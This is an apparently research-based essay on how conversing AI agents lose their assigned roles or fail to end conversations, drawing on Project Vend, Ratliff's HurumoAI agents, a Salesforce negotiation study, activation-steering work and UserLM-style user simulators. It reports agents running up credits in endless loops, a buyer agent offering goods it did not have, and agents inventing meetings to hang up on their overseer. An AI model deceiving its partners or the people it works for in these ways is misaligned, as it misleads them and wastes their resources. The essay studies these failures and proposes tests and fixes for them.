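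Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes long, unplanned conversations between two agents. In the experiment's second phase, Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, and Seymour Cash acted as the shop's chief executive. Both agents used the same model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been chatting all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence".

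In the exchange Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius congratulates Cash and offers an "ultimate final response and conclusion". Their messages give the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes, but also report an infinite sales pipeline. Almost every line declares something final or complete, so the models could clearly produce the language of an ending without ending the conversation. This language doesn't prove that either agent had recognized that the work was over, because each may have been copying the other's style.

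Anthropic eventually dealt with the all-night chats through "more aggressive prompting". This shows that the models could stop, or at least stay on business, but not whether the new prompt overrode a habit or supplied an instruction the old one lacked. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, but the examples it gives are overly generous business decisions, not the chats. Anthropic doesn't report what the conversations cost or what triggered each reply, so the program may have contributed to them. Similar drift occurs when models talk without a task.

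The journalist Evan Ratliff is sceptical of what such stories show about a model. In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he argued that outsiders can't interpret experiments like Anthropic's without the full prompt, because a single word about being philosophical could turn the agents' conversation to philosophy. His own agents, which play startup employees, talk about startups for as long as he lets them, usually up to an hour.

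Ratliff's agents have trouble ending conversations. He created them for HurumoAI, a company he documented in his podcast Shell Game. They run on a platform called Lindy and do nothing until something triggers them, such as an email or a Slack message. Once several agents share a conversation, they trigger each other. One says it went hiking at the weekend, another says it loves that trail, and a third responds to the second. According to Ratliff, this can continue for hours, until the account runs out of credits.

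*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes one such episode. After Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates. By the time he shut them down, they had used up $30 in credits, at up to 20 cents a message. The agents had apparently taken the joke as a real task, so this wasn't a politeness loop, but they hadn't agreed on when the planning would be complete.

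The problem is worse in groups than in pairs. HurumoAI had five agents. If every message triggered a reply from all four colleagues, one remark would produce 4 replies, then 16, then 64, or 84 in total. The offsite conversation grew far more slowly, so most messages can't have triggered a reply from everyone. Ratliff now tells the agents to comment only once or twice in a given conversation. If all five obey a limit of two, the conversation ends after at most ten messages. He has often switched between models and doesn't say which ones ran during the loops. By the February 2026 interview, he mostly used recent versions of Claude and still needed these instructions.

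The same agents can easily end a phone call. When Ratliff proposed that Megan, the head of sales and marketing, replace a colleague as chief executive, she would often invent another meeting and say she had to go. Other agents have hung up on him when he criticised their work. Schegloff and Sacks note that "I gotta go" can interrupt a topic and doesn't invite the other person to raise a new one. Ratliff's agents had evidently learned to use this closing when a conversation became awkward, but they have no such excuse to leave a friendly conversation about hiking trails.

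## Customer and seller agents that take on each other's role

Agents that have a tool for ending a conversation can still lose their role before they use it. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research gave such a tool to agents that bought and sold hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. They counted how often an agent began to speak as its partner, which they call echoing. Their study, posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, allows some comparison of causes because it covers models from four companies, while CAMEL's role flips all came from one 2023 model.

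### Two agents with private goals

Each agent has an identity, an objective, its own tools and a scoring rule. The agents exchange only messages, so neither can see the other's tools, score or reasoning. In the sample hotel prompt, the customer has a budget of $150 a night. It needs Wi-Fi, prefers a king bed, and would like breakfast and late checkout. It earns a point for every dollar it saves, five points for the Wi-Fi and three for each of the extras. The hotel agent earns ten points for completing a booking, a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit, and a little more for selling better beds and amenities. A lower price raises the customer's score and reduces the hotel's, but both gain from a deal.

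An agent may call its model up to ten times before sending a message, for example to look up prices or store an offer. The conversation ends when the agents finish the task or when each has had 12 turns.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 customer models, counting a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. They paired each with three sellers: GPT-4o, GPT-5 at medium effort, and Gemini-2.5-Pro at medium effort. These 66 pairings traded in the three markets. The researchers also ran consultations between a doctor and a patient as a comparison without a sale. The study includes more than 2,500 conversations in total.

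GPT-4o also served as the judge, reading each completed conversation and deciding whether either agent had used language or pursued aims that belonged to its partner. Human reviewers agreed with it 91.1% of the time. The paper gives the sample size as 150 conversations, but its published ratios fit a sample of 90, half of them flagged by the judge. If the sample was 90, the reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 flagged conversations and found two missed cases among the other 45. If those error rates held for every model, a measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 62%, and a measured 5% would mean about 9%, so the gaps between models would be a little smaller than the measured rates suggest.

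The choice of judge makes a larger difference. On a shared sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of the conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%, with two other judges in between. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that their rates may be too low. But GPT-4o missed very few of the cases people noticed, so the stricter judges may have flagged borderline remarks.

### A booking that went through

In one hotel conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro at low reasoning effort played the customer, and GPT-5 played the hotel. The hotel agent offered a king room with Wi-Fi, breakfast and a 2 pm checkout for $145, or for $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. The customer took the $140 offer and gave its name as John Smith, and the hotel agent confirmed the reservation.

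The customer then sent the confirmation back almost word for word. It addressed the hotel agent as Mr. Smith, added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" and asked whether it could help with anything else.

The mistake did no obvious damage, because the booking was already complete. Under the scoring rule in the sample prompt, the deal was worth 21 points to the customer: ten for the price, five for the Wi-Fi, and three each for breakfast and late checkout.

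In a car sale, the mistake came earlier and even helped the agent that made it. The dealer wanted $35,500 for a Toyota RAV4 and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer, again Gemini-2.5-Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

A supply-chain conversation shows how the failure could do harm. The seller told the buyer, which ran on OpenAI's o3 at high effort, that its catalogue had no details for a type of battery cell. The buyer replied with a formal offer to supply 100,000 of the cells itself for $320,000, with delivery in 25 days, although nothing in the exchange suggests that it had any.

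Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing makes deals worse. They report that the value of the outcome varied widely within a single set-up, but that variation could have other causes. They make a stronger case that success scores can miss echoing. Agents completed the task in 93.2% of all runs, and the judge examined only completed runs, so every echoing conversation in the results had counted as a success.

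### Which models lost their role

Average rates ran from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. The table gives the range across the three markets where the paper reports one.

| Customer's model | Echoing when trading | Average turn of the first slip | Echoing in medical consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 | 15–18% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 3 to 4 | none |
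| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 3 to 4 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average | not given | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average | not given | none |

The market mattered a great deal for some models. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but in only 17% of supply-chain negotiations.

More detailed prompts had only a limited benefit. The simplest prompt only named the role. A second described a person looking for a room, and a third added that the customer was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64 and 73% under all three.

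More reasoning hardly helped either. The average failure rate was 37.7% without reasoning, and 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Comparing the same models with and without reasoning also showed little benefit.

Across all models, the first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, and echoing conversations averaged 9.6 turns. The slip therefore typically came about four-fifths of the way through, when many agents would have been closing the deal. In the hotel example, the customer couldn't have copied a confirmation before the hotel sent one, so a late slip may depend on the stage of the sale as much as on the length of the conversation. A developer could test this by making the agents negotiate for longer before they book. If the slip still came at the confirmation, length would matter less than it seems to.

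### The case for training as the cause

Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that the failure comes from training. Companies mostly train chat models to act for a business, as a booking agent or a sales assistant, while a person plays the customer. On this account, a model given the unfamiliar role of customer reverts to acting for the business.

The best evidence for a dialogue prior is that customers lost their role more often than sellers in all three markets, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers chose three strong models with low echoing rates as sellers and paired them with a much more varied group of customers. The judge's instructions for the hotel conversations also list typical signs of a customer talking like a hotel, but not of a hotel talking like a customer. A fairer comparison would use the same model on both sides and give the judge equal guidance about each.

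More reasoning effort made no clear difference, which also fits the training account, since a model that only needed time to work out its role should have improved. But the models may not have used the extra reasoning for that purpose. In the traces that the researchers read, models planned how to raise their score or close the deal, and rarely checked whether a reply suited their role. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a model did check.

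GPT-5 is also a chat-tuned assistant, yet it echoed in at most 10% of conversations in any market, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well without any reasoning. This contradicts the simplest version of the account, since assistant training evidently doesn't have to produce the failure, although some feature of how Google trained Gemini-2.5-Flash might. The Llama models also had low rates, and Llama-3.1-8B is small, so a general lack of capability doesn't explain the ranking either.

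Most models also never flipped when playing patients, which is hard to explain by distance from the assistant's usual role. A patient is as far from that role as a hotel guest is, so patients should have flipped about as often as customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's authority keeps the roles apart. In one exception, a patient played by Gemini-2.5-Flash began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, calling them "your" readings.

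Training a model to play the customer would test the account more directly, and the developers of UserLM tried something close to that.

### Stating the role in every reply

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing most by requiring each reply to have two fields, one for a short description of the agent's role and one for the message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, about 9% of conversations still contained echoing.

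They tested the fix only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine tools with a fixed format. This excluded the model that failed most often. The overall average of about 33% is also the wrong baseline for the 9%, because the tested models included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which seldom echoed even without the fix.

The fix still shows that these models could usually keep their role if they had just written it down, but it leaves unclear whether writing it down overrode a habit of acting as an assistant or made up for a forgotten prompt.

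An earlier attempt to remind agents of their identity backfired. Every few turns, the program added a reminder to the end of the agent's own last message in the stored history. One customer agent then told the hotel that the reservation was confirmed and, under a heading about reasserting its identity, added, "You are a customer agent." The model had apparently learned from its history that its messages end this way. The failure shows that reminders need careful placement, but it provides little evidence about whether they work.

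### Fading attention to the system prompt

One explanation for the late slips is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, give every earlier token a weight when they produce the next one. The weights in each part of the network that computes them, called an attention head, add up to one. The system prompt's share is

π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

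where α₁ to αₙ are the weights on its n tokens. As new messages arrive, they compete for the same total.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, studied the effect with two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model from 2023. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to answer in French or to be joyful. The copies talked for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program, such as a language detector. Across 200 pairs of instructions, the agents followed their own instructions less and less and gradually took on their partner's, which is close to what the hotel customer did.

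The researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they show, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the agent wrote a message, then dropped sharply at the next turn. This shows only that attention to the prompt and instruction-following decline together, so the researchers also changed the attention directly. They replaced the prompt's share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The larger model then followed its instructions for longer, but its score on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. Repeating the prompt also helped, particularly in later rounds. Both results support the explanation that drift comes from declining attention to the prompt, although extra attention might help even if the drift had another cause.

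If fading attention to the prompt caused the echoing at Salesforce, slips should become more likely as the conversation goes on, and a reminder close to the reply should prevent them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found both. Fading attention is a weaker explanation for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which slipped early, at turn 3 or 4 on average, though those averages are based on few cases. It also doesn't explain why customers slipped more often than sellers, whose attention to their prompts would fade too.

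Models from 2026 still drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 messages, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of this decline may be natural, since a student who has already described the day has fewer symptoms left to show. The researchers didn't check for role flipping.

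Leins and colleagues also tried reminders. Inserting the full description of the student again slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a short note to remember the persona slowed it by 22 to 27%. Each reminder stayed in the student's input for only one reply, which may explain why even the full description, placed right next to the reply, didn't help more, as the attention account would predict. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the interval included a full reminder, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when it didn't. The second figure includes the steep early drop, so it exaggerates the difference, but the reminders still seem to have worked for about as long as they stayed in the input.

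In the best method, which slowed the decline by 87%, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote instructions about what to change. This suggests that models sometimes need help acting out a role they already know. However, the instructions drew on the same list of symptoms that the judges used, so part of the gain may have come from targeting what the judges looked for.

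### The pull of the default assistant

The other account concerns what a model shifts to when it leaves its role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost, and gave every character 240 questions under five prompts. For each character and for the model answering as itself, they averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes.

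The Assistant Axis is the direction in a model's activations that runs from the average character to the default assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards the assistant end, while ghost and bard lie towards the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, the model became more likely to identify as the character it was assigned. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

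The content of the message a model had just received explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of its next reply on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for practical help kept models near the assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature moved them away.

Practical requests could also return a model to its assistant role. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who arranged insider trading, and it answered the harmful questions in every run. After several ordinary questions about how to research shares, its activations returned to the assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused to explain how to get a fake passport.

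This account predicts that the customer agent will slip into the assistant role more than the hotel agent, an asymmetry that fading attention does not explain. The hotel agent's job is already close to an assistant's, so a slip would change its behavior little. The customer's role is probably less like an assistant's, and the hotel agent keeps sending it practical questions about dates, prices and whether to proceed. The slip should depend more on the latest message than on the number of turns, and would come late only if the closing stage brings more messages that call for an assistant.

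The accounts also differ on which role the customer takes up. Without a strong prompt, a customer may copy whoever it is talking to, but the axis account predicts that it will return to being a helpful assistant. The hotel conversations can't easily distinguish the two, since the partner was itself a helpful assistant. The customer that welcomed its partner to the Business Center Hotel was copying, because a generic assistant would not have named a hotel, but the offer of further help could fit either account. A rude private seller would make a better partner for the test, because a customer that became rude would be copying, while one that became helpful would be returning to its default.

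Researchers could also intervene on the axis itself. Lu and colleagues stopped models from moving too far from the assistant with the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it. If the position falls below the limit τ, the rule raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' general ability. With "max" in place of "min", the same rule would stop a customer agent from getting too close to the assistant. If echoing then became rarer, the pull of the assistant would be a likely cause.

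Even that result wouldn't mean that everything comes from chat training, because Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions in Gemma's base model. When they pushed base models along the axis, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, so chat training seems to have built the assistant largely from characters already in the base models. Their study didn't include reasoning models or any of the strongest models. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't examine activations, and nobody has yet connected the axis to the failed bookings.

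An accident with a later model gives some evidence on both accounts. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic check-in messages, the agent began to speak of Paul as someone else. The program had included Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn.

When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, for example when the agent denied being in contact with its user. None of the 20 sessions with the description on every turn failed. A single automatic message could cause the failure, and 15 messages had no greater effect than one, which does not fit well with a gradual loss of identity through repetition. Agents that had lost the role typically identified themselves as Claude.

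Losing the description wasn't enough on its own to make the agent lose its identity. If Paul had talked to a person in character just before the description was lost, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions. The agent can't attend to a missing prompt, so the conversation itself must have preserved the role. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that recent messages matter most, and training appears to have determined what the agent fell back on. The comparison with Salesforce is loose, since the customer agents there had their prompts throughout.

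### Mistaking the partner for a user

Some of the hotel customers may have been confused about whom they were talking to. The sample prompt begins "You are a customer agent", which could also describe someone who serves customers. The agent is told about a commission, asked to give friendly replies, and told that it is booking a room for a human. In the strictest version, the agent is told that it is booking for itself, but the rest of the prompt still mentions the human.

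The human never appears in the conversation. If the program swapped the labels in the usual way, the customer agent received the hotel's messages labelled as the user's. One reasoning trace from a Gemini-2.5-Pro customer fits this explanation well. The agent wrote that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details back to the user. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that such traces may only rationalise a decision after the fact.

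The same confusion would explain another conversation, in which Gemini-2.5-Flash was the customer. It told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you," which customer agents did have a tool to do, then listed what the hotel would be getting and asked whether it could assist with anything else. This message makes little sense from either a guest or a hotel, but a travel assistant would say it to a client. The judge would still count it as echoing, because its instructions classify "I've reserved the room for you" as hotel language. The mistake would depend on assistant training, but a developer could prevent it by specifying who is speaking.

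The closest follow-up, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), suggests that such labels can matter a great deal. It paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in every combination, with one agent playing a person seeking help and the other responding. In the first version, both agents worked from a shared transcript whose labels didn't match the help-seeker's point of view. In one conversation, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked for advice, got some, and then asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By the end, the client was offering emotional support and the responder was thanking the client.

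Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82% of these conversations, depending on the pairing, with the highest rate between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Luo and Laban then relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking its own messages SELF and the other agent's PARTNER. With the same models and character descriptions, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing.

These were ordinary chat-tuned models, so assistant training alone can't have caused the failure, though it may have contributed. Luo and Laban suggest that the training gives the client a tendency to advise, that confusing labels allow this tendency to show, and that each slip then becomes an example for both agents to follow.

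Salesforce's program probably didn't have the same fault. The code for its failed reminder looks for an agent's own last message under the "assistant" label, so each agent's history already separated its own words from its partner's. But "user" is a less precise label than "partner", and Luo and Laban's clients also had a much clearer role, with a prompt that said they were real humans.

Their results also raise a doubt about the lowest rates in the Salesforce study, the 2 to 10% recorded for GPT-5. After the relabelling, an automatic judge, Qwen-max, still flagged 3 to 24% of the conversations in each pairing, and the human annotators cleared them all. The Salesforce study used a different judge, GPT-4o, and the people who checked its work confirmed most of its flags. But they checked a mixed sample, so some of the GPT-5 flags could be false alarms.

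Nobody appears to have repeated the Salesforce negotiations with models released in 2026. A new run could give the customer an unambiguous role and label each incoming message as the hotel's. If Gemini-2.5-Flash still lost its role in two conversations out of three, confusion about who the user is would be a poor explanation, and the influence of its training would be a better one.

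## Training a model to be the user instead of the assistant

If assistant training makes a customer agent start talking like the hotel's agent, a model trained to write the customer's side should keep its role better. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Flipping the Dialogue*. The team, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, trained two models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, to write what people type to a chatbot, and compared them with ordinary assistants prompted to act as users.

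Testing an assistant over many turns requires someone for it to talk to, and people are slow and expensive, so developers usually prompt a second assistant to play the user. If the second assistant slips back into helping, or never ends the chat, the test won't reliably show how the first will do with real people.

### Flipping the conversations

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues began with 478,498 conversations in English. They removed near-duplicates, including 81,196 built on a single prompt template, which left 384,336. They used 343,951 of these for training and kept the rest for validation and testing, with no person's conversations in more than one group.

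GPT-4o then read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, such as recommendations of places to see in Algeria. This summary, called the intent, was deliberately kept general. In early trials, a model without an intent was hard to steer towards a task, and a model with a fully detailed intent just repeated it.

An assistant learns to predict its own next message from the conversation so far:

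P(aₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the user's message in round t and aₜ is the assistant's. UserLM learns the other half, given the intent g:

P(uₜ | g, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

After the assistant's last message, the model is trained to predict a special token that ends the conversation. A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 training examples, one of which is an ending. About a third of the 1,047,930 training examples taught the model to end the conversation, which ordinary assistant training does little to teach.

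Both models started from Llama base checkpoints. Naous and colleagues first measured how well they predicted what real people wrote, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On user messages from PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.42. Llama3-8b-Instruct, the chat-tuned version of the same base model, scored 36.29, and the base model itself scored 40.86.

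The base model did slightly worse than the assistant, which suggests that assistant training had not destroyed an ability to write like a user. UserLM therefore seems to have learned a skill that neither of the other models had, though it may also have avoided some habits that come from assistant training.

### Ending the chat, keeping the role and keeping the goal

The prompted assistants had fairly detailed instructions, which described how users make typos, put little effort into typing and reveal information over several turns. They were also instructed to send the ending marker once the user had what they wanted. The table gives the main results in percent.

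| Model | Training for the user's role | Ending the conversation (F1) | Kept the user's role | Kept the original intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | none, prompted | 3.47 | 77.55 | 54.95 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | none, prompted | 3.51 | 63.25 | 78.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none, prompted | 15.31 | 80.20 | 88.70 |
| GPT-4o | none, prompted | 1.38 | 38.85 | 70.95 |
| USP-8b, an earlier user model | from a base model | 21.31 | 98.05 | 97.55 |
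| UserLM-1b | from a base model | 56.83 | 91.30 | 93.55 |
| UserLM-8b | from a base model | 63.54 | 93.95 | 94.65 |
| UserLM-8b, alternative version | from Llama3-8b-Instruct | 56.96 | 95.45 | 97.75 |

For the ending test, the researchers checked whether each model sent the marker at the point where the real person in PRISM had stopped. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's stops that matched a real ending, with recall R, the share of real endings at which it stopped:

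F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o's score of 1.38% means it caught only about seven real endings in 1,000, unless nearly all of its stops were wrong. GPT-4o-mini rarely stopped, but it was usually right when it did.

F1 favours a model that stops often. If a quarter of the decision points were real endings, a model that stopped at every decision point would score 40%, so some of UserLM's lead may come from how often it stops rather than from good timing. The test also counts a stop only if the model outputs the marker. A simulated user that wrote "Thanks, that's all I needed" without the marker would count as having continued, like the agents in a politeness loop that say goodbye but never send the stop word.

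In the role test, the user first asks the assistant a multiple-choice question. In the paper's example, the user asks for the nickname of the monster the beauty loved and offers four choices: beast, ugly, ugliness and satellite. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user to answer instead. GPT-4o wrote this reply in advance. The model being tested then writes the user's next message. If the message contains one or two of the choices, the model has answered its own question and fails. A message with all four passes, because it usually repeats the question.

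On 2,000 such questions, GPT-4o failed 61% of the time and UserLM-8b about 6%. This failure is close to role flipping in its simplest form, but the scoring is crude. A real person might well reply "Is it beast?", which would count as a failure, while a message that wandered off the subject would pass. Naous and colleagues also have no human score for comparison.

The last test examined whether a simulated user gives up its goal too easily. For example, the user asks who sang the song "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o judged that UserLM-8b stuck to its question in about 95% of 2,000 cases, compared with 71% when GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues suspect that sycophancy makes assistant models accept such suggestions when they are prompted to play the user.

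Other researchers had trained USP-8b to write user messages from about 95,000 different conversations. For this comparison, the ending marker was described only in its prompt. USP-8b kept its role and intent better than UserLM-8b but ended conversations far less accurately. Learning to write a user's messages may therefore be enough to keep the role, while ending conversations at the right time may require training on examples of users ending them. USP-8b may instead have ended conversations less accurately because it follows prompts poorly.

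### Better assistants and different starting points

Naous and colleagues report that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on all three tests, which fits this claim well. The two Llama assistants don't fit it, because the larger one was worse at keeping the user's role but much better at keeping the user's intent, and no different at ending conversations.

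The paper's three other measures cover the variety of opening messages, how much a model copies from its intent, and whether a detector classifies its text as human-written. Across all six measures, each larger assistant beats its smaller counterpart on three. The scores support the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user. A strong model may also fail the role test more often partly because it has more answers to give away.

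For UserLM itself, size helped. The 8b version beat the 1b version on every measure.

The researchers also trained versions of UserLM from chat-tuned checkpoints, but base checkpoints were the better starting point overall. When trained from a base checkpoint, UserLM-8b ended conversations more accurately, and the detector rated its messages as 80% likely to be human, compared with 57% for the chat-tuned version. The chat-tuned version was slightly better at keeping its role and intent.

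The paper's most useful comparison for explaining role flipping is between Llama3-8b-Instruct with only a prompt and the same model after training as a user. The prompted model kept the user's role 63% of the time, and the trained model did so 95% of the time. The intent score rose from 78% to 98%. Both versions are the same size and had the same earlier training, so a lack of general ability can't explain the original failures. Earlier assistant training didn't make the failures permanent either, and it had a more lasting effect on the model's style than on its role.

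A dialogue prior predicts this result, but the new examples may also have taught the model a skill it lacked, such as knowing what a person types when a chatbot fails to help. Naous and colleagues didn't train a second copy as an assistant for comparison or run the original base models on the three tests.

The two groups also had different tasks. UserLM writes directly as the user. The assistants are prompted to generate the next thing they would say to the system, so they are still doing an assistant's task, which is writing a line on request. Part of the gap may come from this difference in tasks rather than from training.

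### Where UserLM still fails

In a further experiment, UserLM-8b held 650 live conversations with a GPT-4o assistant about short programs and arithmetic problems. It needed four restrictions to do this acceptably:

- It couldn't begin a message with "I", "You" or "Here", because too many of its messages began that way.
- It couldn't send the ending marker.
- Its messages had to be between three and 25 words long.
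- The program discarded any message that copied an earlier one, or the intent, word for word.

Naous and colleagues blame the model's small size. The copying resembles the repeated instructions in CAMEL, but nobody had trained this model as an assistant, so assistant habits are evidently not necessary for that failure. Because the researchers had disabled the ending marker, the experiment doesn't show whether UserLM would end a live conversation at a sensible point.

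The assistant solved 57.4% of the tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o did. The researchers consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate. Most of the drop came from the arithmetic problems, where the success rate fell from 85% to 46%, compared with a fall from 70% to 63% on the programming tasks. The assistant needed every piece of information in an arithmetic problem to solve it, but UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the information, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do forget things, but nobody checked whether they forget this much.

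*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tested UserLM-8b in a role closer to that of the Salesforce customers. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an airline or a shop to change a booking or an order, and an agent with access to the company's records tries to help. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. Their index, from 0 to 100, averages six scores for how closely a simulated customer matches people in behaviour, in the agent's success rate and in ratings of the service.

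UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o at 71.2 and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When a conversation went badly, UserLM-8b reacted more like people did than GPT-4o did. But it included nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details as people did, and it used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

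UserLM also sometimes opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". Although it was trained only as a user, it took its partner's role in its first message, before there was any conversation to copy or time for its attention to the prompt to fade. Zhou and colleagues think that specialised user models, including UserLM, are poor at following instructions for complex roles. The setting was also new to UserLM, because the people in its training data were talking to ChatGPT rather than to an airline.

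These slips show that assistant training isn't necessary for role loss either. It could still contribute, since a small model can fail for reasons that don't affect a larger one. UserLM's task also didn't involve negotiating, using tools or pursuing a score, so its results provide little direct evidence about why customer agents lost their role more often than sellers.

### Simulated users that are too easy to please

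Most simulated users are still prompted assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that they remain the usual choice for training new assistants, even though research has found them predictable and cooperative.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing a customer, used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself by typing "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. GPT-4o introduced itself in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

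Such customers make an agent look better than it is. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Zhou and colleagues explicitly told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, but this didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

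People don't necessarily notice the problem in a short chat. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to play users in conversations about subjects such as friendship and travel plans. Crowdworkers rated these simulated users 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the assistants they talked to 3.47. Every conversation stopped after five turns, so the simulated users never had to decide when to leave, and sounding human is much easier than behaving as a particular person would.

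Further training along UserLM's lines has produced better results. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained models of four and nine billion parameters on users' messages, then on people's own accounts of why they had sent them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward the models for 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as hiding a requirement or refusing to clarify. On one benchmark of how closely simulated users follow real conversations, the nine-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6, so a small model can still act as a convincing user.

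Phan and colleagues also report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82 to 84% of τ-bench tasks when frontier models played the customer, and in 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent rather than from easier customers.

### Willing to leave, but not at the right time

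A model's activations offer a way to shift it towards the user's role without retraining. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction v for the user's role. They then pushed the model along it with the rule

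h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is an activation and α sets the strength, so α = 0.3 adds a push 30% as long as the activation itself. The direction pointed away from most of the assistant traits they examined, including being accommodating and cooperative.

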